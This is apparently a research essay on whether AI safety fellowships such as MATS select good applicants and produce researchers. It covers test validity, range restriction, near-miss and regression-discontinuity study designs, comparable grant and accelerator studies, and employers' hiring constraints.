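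The AUC figures imply that a was between about 0.35 and 0.55. Nobody knows b, but 0.5 is a reasonable guess. If a is 0.45 and b is 0.5, a true correlation of 0.2 would shrink to 0.02 among fellows, which is consistent with what MATS found. A true correlation of 0.5 would shrink only to 0.39, well above what MATS found.

The coding test probably doesn't strongly predict how fellows perform, but it could still be a modest predictor. MATS has good reason not to choose among strong applicants based on small differences in their coding scores, but much less reason to stop checking whether applicants can program. Its empirical track for the cohort starting in January 2027 still includes a coding assessment of three to five hours.

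People can also use range restriction to excuse a test that doesn't work. Sealy, Saunders and colleagues (2019), in *The GRE over the entire range of scores lacks predictive ability*, studied a Vanderbilt University programme that collected applicants' scores on the GRE, a standard graduate admissions test, but ignored them when choosing students. The students' scores ranged from the 1st to the 91st percentile but still didn't predict success in biomedical doctorates. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, found that earlier researchers had overcorrected for range restriction, and concluded that hiring methods remain useful but predict job performance considerably less well than people had thought.

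### How much the whole application predicts

MATS also tested how well everything it knew about applicants, taken together, predicted mentors' ratings. This included education, coding score and, for cohorts 8 and 9, reviewers' scores for things like publication record and research independence. *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* reports that these features explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings in cohorts 7, 8 and 9. Its text gives a figure below 25% for every cohort, which contradicts its table for cohorts 8 and 9.

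Even these percentages probably overstate how well the application predicts performance, because with so few fellows a formula can fit the data partly by luck. The calculations seem to have used five features for the first cohort and nine for the others. Five features with no connection to performance would appear to explain about 9% of the variation among 57 people, and nine would appear to explain about 17% among 55. Range restriction has the opposite effect, making the application look less useful than it is, and the data can't show which error is larger.

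The composite score for summer 2026 was better at predicting whether any mentor would rank an applicant, with an AUC of 0.82 across the empirical track. Much of that was automatic, because the score had been used to eliminate many of the applicants whom no mentor ranked. Among applicants who reached the mentors, the AUC was 0.68.

Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI also gave 87 of these applicants a five-hour engineering test, which the staff had designed without reference to MATS's scoring. MATS's *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* reports that scores on this test had a correlation of 0.05 with the composite and 0.15 with the coding test. MATS notes that all 87 had already passed several rounds of selection, so range restriction could explain much of this result too.

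### What are mentors rating?

Mentors' ratings may be part of the difficulty. Mentors score each fellow on skill in the subject, carrying out research, knowledge of AI safety, and commitment to the mission. MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* found that a single factor explained 60% to 69% of the variation in these scores, depending on the cohort. If the four scores were unrelated, it could explain only about a quarter.

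The analysis calls this a halo effect, meaning that a mentor who likes a fellow's work scores them highly on everything. That is likely, but some people may really be good at all four. Either way, the ratings mostly reflect one overall impression, so a programme can't learn much from them about which skills to select for.

Mentors' ratings correlate only weakly with another measure of good research, the grades reviewers give to the research plan each fellow writes during the programme. MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* found correlations of 0.23, 0.11 and 0.06 in the three cohorts. The grades had almost no connection with whether fellows later published. Perhaps a good plan, a satisfied mentor and a published paper require different abilities. If so, an application can't predict all three equally well, and a programme has to decide which it cares about.

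Applications do somewhat better at predicting publications. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* reports AUCs of 0.72 to 0.78, but it tested its formulas on the same people used to build them, which inflates these figures. For the two most recent cohorts, the most useful feature was the reviewers' score for past publications. People who have already published tend to publish again, which is more a sign of good selection than of good training.

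People disagree about whether MATS's fellows are getting better, partly because they disagree about what counts as good. A MATS representative has said that coding scores and mentors' ratings have risen consistently. MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* gives average ratings of 7.2, 7.3, 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 for cohorts 6 to 9, which is at most a slight rise. But mentors may compare fellows with others in the same cohort, in which case ratings would stay flat even if everyone improved. A critic in the field has argued that the typical fellow has become worse, because many can't explain why AI might threaten humanity's survival. The representative disputed this, but agreed that more mentors now mainly want people who can run experiments well.

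### Testing research taste

In summer 2026, 393 applicants took a test in which they assessed an imaginary research project. According to MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?*, mentors ranked 47% of those in the top grade and 12% of those in the bottom grade. The test scores had almost no correlation (0.03) with the composite score for the rest of the application, so the test seems to measure something different.

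This is encouraging, because research taste is the skill that coding tests and CVs are least likely to reveal. But the test has so far predicted only whom mentors choose, and mentors may have looked at the results before choosing. Mentors have presumably rated the summer fellows by now, so MATS could check whether those who scored higher also did better research.

Applicants can also cheat. MATS flagged 24 people for misusing AI on the test, and their average score was almost the same as the top grade's. Mentors ranked only three of them. MATS won't catch everyone, and as AI models improve, a take-home test may increasingly measure which model an applicant used.

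### One researcher's view of 60 newcomers

For *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy* (Chan, 2023), an anonymous senior researcher checked how well they could recognise promise in new researchers. They listed 60 people they had met before 2021, who were then junior and already motivated by AI safety, and rated how promising each had seemed then and how promising each seemed now.

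On a 10-point scale, the average change was 0.05 points, so the researcher had been neither too generous nor too harsh overall. But the standard deviation of the changes was 1.37 points, which is a lot when most ratings fell between 5 and 8. If one newcomer had started at 7 and another at 6, and their ratings then changed independently by typical amounts, the second would have about a 30% chance of now being ahead.

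The researcher was worst at spotting the best people. The two with the highest current ratings had at first seemed "somewhat above average" and "below average". The people who seemed most promising at first mostly stayed at that level or dropped slightly.

The true errors were probably larger, because the researcher guessed the early ratings years later, knowing how people had turned out. Some people may also have changed. Someone who seemed average in 2019 may have been average then and improved later, which no interviewer could have foreseen.

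Beth Barnes, who was running the evaluations project at the Alignment Research Center, told Chan that even long work trials show employers what a person can do now, when they usually want to know how fast that person will improve. Barnes herself probably scored below the usual pass mark on a bootcamp's coding test, but the bootcamp let her in.

Stories like this are weak evidence against a test, though they are popular in the field. Small (2017) used computer simulations to show that we should expect some successful scientists with low test scores even if the test predicts success, because success depends on several things. Chan also heard mainly from people who succeeded after a rejection. We'd need to know how many people with low scores never became researchers.

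### Two student fellowships

Student groups in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, have checked their fellowship admissions in the same way. These fellowships are introductory discussion courses, so the results are about interest and participation, not research.

The group at Yale compared fellows' interview scores with how involved they later became. The correlations over four rounds were −0.23, 0.10, 0.01 and −0.07. No round had more than 17 fellows, so quite a strong relationship could have gone undetected, but the group decided that the interviews didn't justify turning people away.

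At the London School of Economics, total application scores explained about 35% of the variation in how well fellows did overall. Most of that predictive power came from the interview, while written evidence of altruism, career prospects, open-mindedness and commitment added none that was detectable. Applicants were interviewed in groups and discussed the kind of material covered in the course. An interview that closely resembles the work may predict performance better than a written form, though the sample was small and some of the same people may have scored both the applications and the fellows' later performance.

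### How many good applicants does a fellowship miss?

Suppose a fellowship's admissions scores had a correlation of 0.5 with how good a researcher each applicant became. This is fairly optimistic, since the scores would explain 25% of the variation in research ability. If scores and ability both followed a bell curve and the fellowship admitted the top 126 of 2,203 applicants, it would admit only about 32 of the 126 best future researchers, compared with about seven if it chose at random.

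Yet the average person admitted would be better than about 84% of all applicants, so a selection process can miss most of the best people and still create a large selection effect.

MATS's central score would have missed some people whom mentors ranked. Neel Nanda, a MATS mentor, runs a separate selection process with its own training stage. MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* reports that 14 of Nanda's trainees failed the second stage of the main process in summer 2026, but mentors ranked eight of them, mostly through Nanda's process. Those trainees could show their work at length, which ordinary applicants can't do.

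Returning applicants also do better than first-timers. In the same round, mentors ranked 15.2% of the 567 returning applicants and 6.2% of the 1,633 first-timers, according to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*. Some had probably improved since their last attempt, and others may have been good enough the first time. The weakest applicants may also have given up after one rejection, which would raise the rate for those who came back. MATS could separate these explanations by comparing each person's old and new applications, but it asked only whether they had applied before, not when or how far they had got.

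## Would fellowship alumni have become researchers anyway?

None of the programmes has published evidence that could answer this question. In 2026, Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist new to AI safety, audited the public claims of 17 programmes, including MATS, ARENA, SPAR, BlueDot Impact and Anthropic's fellowship. None had published a comparison of its participants with rejected applicants, similar people from outside or a randomly chosen group. The programmes that discussed what participants would have done otherwise had asked the participants themselves, and only two gave a response rate. The audit covered only public documents, so better unpublished evidence may exist.

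### What alumni say would have happened

In MATS's 2024 alumni survey, 78% of respondents said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. This figure combines two very different answers, since someone who says "possibly" may think they would most likely have written the paper anyway. It is also unclear how many people the 78% covers. If it covers only respondents who had published something, it is about 38 people, or roughly a quarter of all alumni of the four programmes surveyed.

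A paper can also depend on a fellowship even if its author's career doesn't. If Ana spends twelve weeks on her mentor's idea, the resulting paper would almost certainly not exist without the fellowship. But she might have written a different one that year, at another fellowship or in her spare time. Asking whether the paper would have existed anyway can therefore overstate the fellowship's effect on her career.

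Some alumni said MATS had sped up their publications, 10% of them by more than six months and 14% by one to six months. But such questions are hard to answer consistently. One respondent, who had organised two conferences, said that the conferences would probably not have happened without MATS, that MATS had sped them up by less than six months, and that it had sped them up by more than six months. The founders of Timaeus, answering more carefully, thought that something like their research agenda would probably have appeared anyway, but more than a year later.

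MATS also found that 30% of alumni would have taken part without a stipend, which was $4,800 a month in summer 2023. Thomas-Walters considers this possibly the most significant result in the survey, because people that motivated are the most likely to have found their own way into alignment research. That is plausible, but people may also be willing to work unpaid because they expect the programme to help them a lot. Medical students pay large sums for their training, and few of them would become doctors without it. The survey result therefore doesn't show whether these highly motivated fellows had another way into the field.

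The most informative answers describe a specific alternative. One former machine learning engineer thought they might have improved more as an engineer by staying in their old job. Another respondent said they probably wouldn't have gone into technical research without MATS, and was less than 70% sure that the change was for the better. Even honest alumni can only guess what they would have done otherwise. Answers like these make it likely that the programme changed some careers, but they don't show how many.

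### Comparing people on either side of the cutoff

Suppose a fellowship ranks its applicants and admits the top 100. Admissions scores predict research ability only loosely, so a different panel might easily have reversed the applicants ranked 100th and 101st. An evaluator could look up everyone ranked from 81st to 120th eighteen months later and compare the 20 who got in with the 20 who didn't. Clark and Martorell made this kind of comparison with high school exit exams.

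The 20 people who got in are probably still slightly stronger on average. A more elaborate method, regression discontinuity, tries to remove that advantage. Ability should change gradually as one moves down the ranking, while admission changes abruptly at the cutoff. If outcomes also change abruptly there, admission is the likely cause. Wang, Jones and Wang (2019), in *Early-career setback and future career impact*, used the method to study American research grants. For a fellowship, the steps would be roughly these:

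1. Check that the chance of attending really does jump at the cutoff.
2. Check that nobody could arrange to land just above it. If staff quietly raised their favourites' scores, there would be suspiciously many applicants just above the cutoff and too few just below.
3. Check that people on the two sides were alike when they applied, for instance in how much they had published.
4. Plot later outcomes against the original scores, fit a line to each side, and measure the gap between the two lines at the cutoff.
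5. Repeat the calculation with wider and narrower bands of scores, to see whether the answer depends on that choice.

A narrow band contains people who are more alike, but fewer of them. Wang and colleagues did not adjust for scores within 5 points of the funding threshold, adjusted with a straight line within 10 points, and allowed a more complicated curve within 25.

Admission rarely settles the matter completely, because some people turn down their places and some rejected applicants get in next time. Suppose 90% of those just above the cutoff eventually attend, and so do 30% of those just below it. After eighteen months, 78% of the first group and 66% of the second are doing alignment research. Landing above the cutoff raised the chance of attending by 60 percentage points and the chance of doing research by 12. If it affected research only through attendance, the effect of attending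 is:

(78 − 66) ÷ (90 − 30) = 12 ÷ 60 = 20 percentage points

This estimate applies to people near the cutoff who attend if they are above it but not if they are below it. It could be quite wrong for the fellowship's strongest applicants.

An evaluator would also need to record what applicants who narrowly missed MATS did instead, because some will go to ERA or LASR Labs. If all of them did, and those programmes worked equally well, the comparison would find no effect of MATS even if nobody could become an alignment researcher without a fellowship. MATS would indeed have added nothing beyond the alternatives, but the result would provide little evidence on whether fellowships as a whole produce researchers.

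### How many people would such a study need?

In Ana's case, the fellowship raised her chance of a research job from 60% to 80%. Suppose the same is true of everyone near the cutoff. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and accept a 5% risk of finding one that isn't there. By the usual formula, each group then needs this many people:

n = (1.96 × √(2 × 0.7 × 0.3) + 0.84 × √(0.8 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.4))² ÷ (0.8 − 0.6)² ≈ 82

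The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. The 0.7 is the average of the two groups' rates. The formula divides by the square of the difference, so detecting a smaller effect takes far more people.

| Fellows doing research | Near misses doing research | People needed in each group | If the study also adjusts for scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60% | 82 | About 330 |
| 80% | 70% | 294 | About 1,200 |
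| 80% | 75% | 1,094 | About 4,400 |

The last column applies to a regression discontinuity study that fits a straight line to scores spread evenly around the cutoff. It needs about four times as many people as the simple comparison because everyone who got in scored higher than everyone who didn't, so the effect of getting in is hard to separate from the effect of the score. People who cross over increase the number needed further. In the example with 90% and 30% attendance, even the simple comparison needs about 219 people in each group instead of 82.

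MATS could run a simple near-miss study, but probably not a full discontinuity study, which would also adjust for applicants' scores. A near-miss study could compare the 63 people on the summer 2026 waiting list with the 63 lowest-ranked of the 126 who received offers. It could reliably detect a difference of about 23 percentage points between the groups. With three rounds of that size, it could detect a difference of about 13 points, but adjusting for scores would raise that to about 27. Waitlisted people who were later admitted would weaken the comparison.

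The earlier cutoff in MATS's process, which uses a language model's grades, would be a poor basis for a study, even though its numerical score makes it look more suitable. Only about 16% of those who passed received an offer, and the rate was probably lower among those who barely passed. Even if attending raised everyone's chance of a research job by 20 percentage points, passing that cutoff would raise it by only about 3. Detecting a difference that small would take more than 3,000 people on each side of the cutoff.

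Thomas-Walters suggests pooling applicants from several programmes. This would produce a usable sample sooner, but it would estimate an average effect across programmes that may differ a lot, so a good result for MATS could hide a bad one for a smaller fellowship.

A funder might also wrongly conclude from a small study that a fellowship had failed. With 30 people in each group, a study would usually find no statistically significant effect even if the fellowship raised its fellows' chances of becoming researchers by 20 percentage points. The range of plausible effects would be more useful to the funder than whether the result was significant.

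### Should the programmes run one?

In reply to the audit, Ryan Kidd of MATS said that the programme's main aim is to get talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible, not to find people who would never have had such careers otherwise. MATS therefore picks the strongest applicants it can and gives them mentors, computing power and colleagues. Kidd also argued that these people would go elsewhere if they had a better option, since a job at a good safety organisation pays more and carries more prestige than MATS.

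This makes it likely that MATS was the best option its fellows had at the time. It doesn't show how long they would have waited for another one. And an aim of speed is fairly easy to test, as Thomas-Walters pointed out, because the date of someone's first job in the field is often public. Suppose fellows are ahead of near misses by 30 percentage points on average in the first year, 20 in the second and 5 in the third. Each fellow has then gained, on average:

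0.30 + 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.55 years of research

If a programme only speeds people up, the gap between its participants and similar people who didn't take part would close over time, but it would last if the programme brings in people who would otherwise have stayed out. MATS could use its older cohorts to check whether the gap lasts.

Kidd also objected to a commenter's suggestion that, as an experiment, MATS randomly choose which of its best applicants to admit for one round. He replied that mentors are volunteers who choose their own fellows, and that the best mentors want to work only with the best people. He thought good mentors were much rarer than good fellows, so the harm from annoying them or wasting their time could outweigh what the programme learned. He also noted that the most important results, such as new organisations and leading research, take 6 to 18 months to appear, which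 is a long time if powerful AI may be only a few years away.

These are reasonable objections to an experiment, but weak objections to a study of past applicants. Such a study wouldn't change who got in or require any mentor to take a fellow they hadn't chosen. MATS also wouldn't have to wait for results, since more than 18 months have passed for everyone who applied before 2025.

Kidd thinks published evidence poorly reflects what funders know. He says Coefficient Giving, a major funder of AI safety, has done several highly detailed evaluations of MATS but has never published them. He agrees that an independent evaluation by a capable team would be better than an internal one, but doubts that many outsiders know enough about AI safety to do it well. People in the field disagree, for example, about whether training models on human feedback has made AI safer.

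An evaluator needs that knowledge to judge whether a fellow's research was worth doing, but not to find out whether the fellow has a research job. Even a detailed evaluation may not measure whether fellows would have become researchers anyway. A funder may mainly want to know whether MATS is the best grant available, and can answer that with a list of impressive alumni and some guesses about the rest. Unless the funder publishes its work, applicants and other donors can't tell how good those guesses were.

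A stronger objection is that a near-miss study, which compares the last applicant admitted with the first one rejected, reveals almost nothing about exceptional participants. Most of the benefit may come from a few such people, as someone who has worked with ML4Good argued about its camps. If one fellow founds an organisation as important as Apollo Research because of MATS, that could outweigh a disappointing result for everyone near the cutoff.

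Thomas-Walters answered that exceptional applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help, so a programme may make its largest difference to the people it barely admits. Either view could be right. Someone who was almost certain to get a research job anyway might still do much better research because of the programme, or meet a co-founder there. A near-miss study is most useful for deciding whether a fellowship should expand from 60 places to 70. To learn about the best fellows, an evaluator would have to ask in each case what else they had been planning, whom they met, and whether their collaborators would have found each other anyway.

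Some programmes don't fill a fixed number of places. ML4Good, for example, may admit everyone who meets its standard, even if that leaves places empty. Comparing applicants just above and just below the standard could still work, because they would be similar, provided that staff don't adjust the standard after seeing who falls on each side. Assessors must also score applicants consistently, and a programme should check this by comparing different assessors' scores for the same person.

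A programme that evaluates itself can also choose the definition of success that makes it look best, or withhold a bad result. It could reduce the first risk by publishing its definitions and method before collecting any data, which would also make it harder to abandon the study unnoticed. It could then remove any mention of the fellowship from copies of applicants' profiles and ask someone who doesn't know who got in to judge whether each applicant works in the field. The programme would also need applicants' consent or another sound legal basis for using their details, which they supplied only to apply for a place.

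The lottery may be more practical than Kidd fears. In summer 2026, MATS could have given places to the 63 highest-ranked applicants and filled the other 63 by lottery from the next 126. If admissions scores correlate at 0.5 with research ability, as in the earlier example, the average fellow would be better at research than about 83% of all applicants, compared with 84% under the usual method.

Mentors would dispute that calculation because it treats fellows as interchangeable. But each mentor could name two people they would be equally happy to take for their last place, with a draw to decide between them, and the most sought-after mentors could opt out. People who lost the draw might feel badly treated, so one commenter proposed giving them a certificate saying they had been good enough to be selected. If employers trusted the certificate, the people who lost would get some of the programme's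 benefit. The study would then mostly measure what attending adds to being selected, which would help anyone trying to separate the effects of teaching and certification.

### A start-up accelerator in Chile

Studies of this kind exist for other competitive programmes. *The Effects of Business Accelerators on Venture Performance* (Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee, 2017) examines Start-Up Chile, a government scheme that gives young companies about $40,000 and six months in a shared office. The data cover 3,258 applicants from seven rounds, 616 of whom took part. Outside judges ranked the applicants, and the scheme usually had room for the top 100.

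Participants were 5.6 percentage points more likely than rejected applicants to raise money afterwards, even after adjusting for factors such as the founder's age and whether the company already had a prototype. But when the researchers compared applicants near the acceptance cutoff, they found no significant benefit in money raised, staff, sales or survival. We would expect this if the scheme had simply picked better companies.

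This is weak evidence that the money and office were useless, though, because the study could easily have missed a useful effect. Officials often departed from the ranking, and some winners declined their places, so landing above the cutoff raised a company's chance of taking part by only about 17 percentage points. The study would have needed roughly 36 times as many applicants to be as precise as one in which everyone followed the ranking.

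Two months into later rounds, participants could also compete for a place in a smaller "entrepreneurship school". They pitched to judges, and staff generally turned down anyone who scored below 3.6. Of the 276 who competed, 59 got in. They met monthly for half an hour with staff, other founders and an industry expert to set goals and account for their progress. They also met prominent visitors and appeared on the scheme's website.

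At the cutoff, Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee estimate that the school raised companies' average capital from about $37,000 to $112,000 and their average number of employees from 0.9 to 1.8, though it didn't help companies survive. These gains were larger than the simple comparison suggested. They think this is because companies that barely got in had fewer other ways to get advice and contacts than the highest scorers did. Their explanation supports Thomas-Walters's side of the argument about exceptional applicants.

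The results are fragile. Leaving out one company raised the p-value for raising any capital from 0.07 to 0.12, and the p-value for employees from 0.10 to 0.16. Companies just above the cutoff were also more likely to have raised money before, mostly from family and friends, although adjusting for this made little difference. Leatherbee sat on Start-Up Chile's advisory board at the time.

If the results are right, guidance and contacts matter more to a newcomer than funding and office space. The MATS survey partly supports this. In it, 72% of alumni called mentorship the most valuable part of the programme or a significant part of its value, but 82% said the same of their peers, and every company in Start-Up Chile had peers in the shared office. The school also publicised its members as the scheme's best, so it may have helped them by signalling their quality to investors rather than by teaching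 them.

The study is also a useful model for collecting data. Standard business databases left out most applicants, and the scheme had no performance data on those who didn't take part, so the researchers searched for every applicant on Facebook, LinkedIn and a database of investments. They also surveyed applicants, but only 9% answered. Alignment programmes could search online for the applicants they rejected. But what the researchers found online agreed only loosely with what founders said in surveys, so a programme should check a sample of its findings by asking people directly.

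### Early-career research grants

*The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) studied the Dutch Veni grant, which gives recent PhDs up to €250,000. The funder followed its rankings strictly, so every winner had a higher score than every loser in the same competition. The study compared the two lowest-ranked winners in each competition with the two highest-ranked losers.

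| Later outcome | Narrowly lost | Narrowly won |
|---|---|---|
| Applied for the next, mid-career grant | 40% | 59% |
| Won the mid-career grant | 10% | 26% |
| Was a full professor 10 to 16 years later | 19% | 28% |

Over eight years, applicants who narrowly won the first grant received about €180,000 more in later research funding than those who narrowly missed it, not counting the first grant itself. Applicants one step apart elsewhere in the ranking won the mid-career grant at about the same rate, which makes it unlikely that the narrow winners were simply better.

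Part of the benefit came from continuing to apply. A quarter of the narrow losers who applied for the mid-career grant won it. If 59% of narrow losers had applied and succeeded at the same rate, about 15% of all narrow losers would have won instead of 10%. So roughly 5 of the 16 points may come from discouragement or a lack of resources, and the rest from winners doing better once they applied. Bol and colleagues suggest that funders tell unsuccessful applicants how close they came. MATS could do this for everyone on its waiting list with almost no effort.

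The study found no sign that the grant improved winners' research. Publications, citations and h-index rose smoothly with rank both before and after the competition, with no jump at the cutoff. The results fit the idea that later panels were impressed by the earlier award, though winners may also have used the extra time to write better proposals. An alignment fellowship could similarly raise its alumni's placement rates without making them better at research. It would then pass a near-miss test based on employment, so an evaluator would also need to compare the quality of work by applicants just above and just below the cutoff.

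American grants had a very different effect. Wang and colleagues followed junior scientists who applied between 1990 and 2005 for an R01, a National Institutes of Health (NIH) grant worth $1.3 million on average. They compared 561 who narrowly won with 623 who narrowly missed. Beforehand, the two groups were similar in 11 respects, including publications, citations and the reputation of their institutions.

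A year later, the share of near misses still active in the NIH system was about 11 percentage points lower than among narrow winners. In the discontinuity analysis, the added chance of leaving permanently was 12.6%. The near misses who stayed published about as many papers as the winners over ten years, but in the first five, 16.1% of their papers were among the most cited 5% in their field, compared with 13.3% for the winners.

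The near misses' advantage doesn't seem to come only from rejection driving out weaker scientists. The researchers removed enough narrow winners to make the dropout rates equal, choosing those with many papers but few highly cited ones. This should have favored the remaining winners, yet the near misses still did better. Scientists who had won comfortably had also been clearly ahead of the near misses before the decision, but the two groups performed about equally well over the following ten years. So rejection may have made some people work harder or choose better problems, though the researchers couldn't identify what had changed. The discontinuity estimates are less certain than the simple comparison, with p-values of 0.04 and 0.05.

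If near misses were a little over a tenth less likely than winners to stay in the system, and the papers of those who stayed were about a fifth more likely to be highly cited, the two groups would have produced roughly the same number of highly cited papers in total. The grants kept more people in the system, but would then have added few highly cited papers. These results therefore don't show that programmes help people by rejecting them.

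Later funding may explain part of the contrast with the Netherlands. Among American scientists who stayed, near misses received only about $0.29 million less from the NIH than winners in the first five years, and no less in the next five. Many near misses must have won another grant fairly soon, whereas the funding gap in the Netherlands kept growing. MATS is probably more like the NIH in this respect, because it often admits people who have applied before. Its rejections may delay strong applicants by a few months and drive away some of those who never reapply.

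Both grant studies also show that a rejected applicant's career is not quite the same as a career without the programme, because rejection itself can affect what people do next. A near-miss comparison measures the difference between getting in and being turned away, so it could make a fellowship look better than it is if rejection discourages people, or worse if it makes them more determined.

### Young doctors at the NIH

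Neither grant is much like a fellowship, because the applicants already had research training and needed money for their own projects. Azoulay, Greenblatt and Heggeness (*Long-term effects from early exposure to research*, 2021) studied the NIH's Associate Training Programs, which are much closer to one. These programs placed young doctors, most of whom had done little research, in experienced scientists' laboratories, usually for two or three years.

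One study followed 3,075 medical graduates who applied to an NIH research training program between 1965 and 1975. It compared attendees with applicants the NIH ultimately turned down, adjusting for differences in their backgrounds. Both groups had passed a first round of selection. Attendees were about twice as likely to take a research-focused job after their training and less likely to move into purely clinical work later. Over their careers, they published more, received more citations and won more grant funding.

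The NIH study is the best evidence that a mentored placement can turn capable people into researchers who would otherwise have done something else. It is weaker evidence than a discontinuity study would provide, because the NIH's scientists chose whom to take and may have noticed promise that isn't in the records. But all the applicants had passed the same first selection, and hidden differences in promise would have to be large to explain a doubling.

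The effect on alignment fellows is probably smaller than the effect on the NIH doctors. Many of the doctors applied during the Vietnam War because a place at the NIH counted as military service, so plenty of them had no firm plan to become scientists, and the programme could change their minds. People who apply to MATS have mostly already decided that they want to work on AI safety, and nearly a third of its surveyed alumni said they would have taken part unpaid. The doctors also spent years in the laboratory, while a MATS fellowship lasts ten or twelve weeks, or up to about fifteen months with the longest extension.

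## What do employers look for, and can they take on more graduates?

Capable fellowship graduates still need to find an employer with room for them. In the last quarter of 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about whom they wanted to hire. They came from AI companies, nonprofits, think tanks, government bodies and funders, and mostly discussed technical work. They trusted their own experience of working with an applicant, or a strong endorsement from a colleague they trusted, more than credentials, interviews or even papers.

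### Why a bad hire costs so much

Most technical organisations in the field have few senior people who can supervise others. Each senior person can supervise only a handful of juniors before the quality of supervision drops, so an organisation may be unwilling to fill another post even when it can afford to. Many organisations hire only people who can work almost unaided from the start.

To see why this makes references so valuable, count a year of useful junior research as 1. Say a good hire produces 1.0 in the first year and uses up senior time worth 0.4, a net gain of 0.6. A bad hire produces 0.1 and uses up 0.8, a net loss of 0.7. If p is the chance that an applicant will turn out well, the employer can expect to gain:

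0.6p − 0.7(1 − p) = 1.3p − 0.7

This is positive only if p is above 54%. If p is 50% after an interview, the employer does better to leave the post empty. If a trusted colleague's recommendation raises p to 70%, hiring becomes worthwhile. These numbers are invented to illustrate the effect of scarce supervision. If senior staff had time to spare, even the bad hire would be a small gain, and the employer could take a chance on almost anyone.

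Some larger organisations had enough supervisors but couldn't hire because of internal limits on staff numbers. MATS also found that frontier AI companies divide the work between researchers, who test new safety methods, and engineers, who build those methods into products. The engineering jobs require years of industry experience and companies tend to fill them with their own staff, so a fellowship is a better route to the research jobs.

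### How far to trust the interviews

MATS has an interest in this finding because a fellowship lets a mentor watch someone work for months and then recommend them, which is what the employers said they valued. MATS published the results with an appeal for donations, and one of its staff, John Teichman, carried out and analysed all the interviews. The write-up gives no counts, so readers can't tell whether a minority or a large majority of the 23 put references first.

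But MATS also published employers' criticism of its format. Several thought a three-month project was often too short to distinguish an independent researcher from someone who does well only under close supervision. The main finding is also plausible for reasons unrelated to MATS, since an employer who can't easily see a candidate's ability will look for someone who has seen it.

*What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Conor Barnes, 2025), a survey by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, has a different emphasis. Leaders of 38 organisations strongly urged applicants to publish their work, including projects, blog posts and things they had built with AI. They also recommended going to events and getting to know people. The two surveys probably disagree less than they seem to, because Barnes was collecting advice for job hunters, who have more control over what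 they publish than over whether a trusted researcher vouches for them.

Several of Barnes's respondents said a BlueDot course or a fellowship could teach a talented person, or someone with one to three years of relevant experience, enough about AI to be hired for roles other than technical research. A short course may therefore help an experienced lawyer or project manager enter the wider field more than it helps anyone become an alignment researcher.

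Neither survey compared what employers said they looked for with whom they had hired. MATS could make this comparison fairly easily, because it holds mentors' ratings for several cohorts and knows where many of those fellows went afterwards.

### Better skills or better information?

The employers in MATS's interviews had several requests for training programmes. About half of these would mainly tell employers more about candidates.

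| What employers asked for | What it would mainly provide |
|---|---|
| A standard evaluation of each fellow by their mentor | Information |
| Four-week work trials | Information |
| Longer observation before a hiring decision | Information, with some extra practice |
| Work in large, shared codebases | Skill |
| Placements inside policy organisations | Skill and contacts |
| Broader knowledge of the field and its strategy | Skill |

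The standard evaluation would cover research taste, speed, communication and independence. Employers complained that ordinary academic references are useless because every professor calls their students brilliant. Alignment mentors could easily do the same, since they like their fellows and want them to find jobs. An 8 out of 10 is informative only if the employer knows that the mentor often gives 5s. Scoring the four qualities separately may not help much, because MATS's existing mentor ratings mostly reflect one overall impression of each fellow.

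Some employers wanted four-week trials used only for hiring, which they thought would let them assess four or five times as many people. This seems to conflict with the complaint that three months is too short, but a month may be enough to show whether someone fits into a particular team, even if it doesn't show whether they can choose their own problems. Participants would get less training, so a fellowship that switched to short trials could place more people a year but leave each of them a less capable researcher than its current fellows.

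Experience with production code more clearly involves skill. A fellow who writes a small program alone doesn't have to navigate a million lines of other people's code or get a colleague to approve a change. Employers suggested that fellows contribute to large codebases and use shared computing clusters. An employer could also inspect a fellow's contributions.

Better information about applicants can help an employer without adding researchers to the field. Suppose a laboratory has one post and 30 qualified applicants, and its senior researchers spend three hours assessing each, for a total of 90 hours. If reliable evaluations let them rule out 25 applicants immediately, they spend only 15 hours assessing the remaining five. That frees 75 hours, almost two working weeks, for research or supervision. The laboratory may also choose someone better suited to the job, but it still hires only one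 person.

In the calculation about good and bad hires, however, a reference did add a researcher, because the employer would otherwise have left the post empty. How much screening benefits the field depends heavily on how often employers would do that. An interviewer could ask each employer whether, without each of its last five junior hires, it would have taken the runner-up, hired someone clearly weaker or hired nobody. MATS had 23 suitable people to ask, but published nothing on this.

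### More than 2,000 fellows a year

In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Weronika Żurek (2026) reviewed the posts and documents she could find on AI safety hiring from about the previous three years. She expected 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish research fellowships in 2026. Kairos and Constellation gave the same range when they announced a new training programme that spring, so the two figures are probably the same estimate.

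Neither source lists the programmes it counts. Kairos runs SPAR, so the total very likely includes SPAR's participants. With more than 500 places a round and perhaps two rounds a year, SPAR could account for 1,000 of the people counted, all part-time. The number of people finishing full-time fellowships may be closer to half the total.

According to Żurek, many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants. Pivotal, a fellowship with 129 alumni, typically accepts about 3% and says similar programmes accept 1% to 5%. The chance of getting into at least one fellowship is higher than these rates suggest, because people apply to several. If 1,000 people all apply to the same five programmes with 30 places each, every programme accepts 3%, but up to 15% of the applicants get in somewhere.

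Żurek also found that many fellowships admit fewer people than they have room for. Apparently, their organisers either think the next applicant on the list isn't worth a mentor's time or can't tell whether that applicant is.

Nobody has published how many alignment research posts open each year, or how many fellows fill them. Even the size of the field is uncertain. Żurek asks for a reliable 2026 estimate and thinks the last good one dates from 2023. The *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* counted 600 full-time technical staff, while Kairos and Constellation refer to a few thousand researchers, perhaps because they include people in policy and universities.

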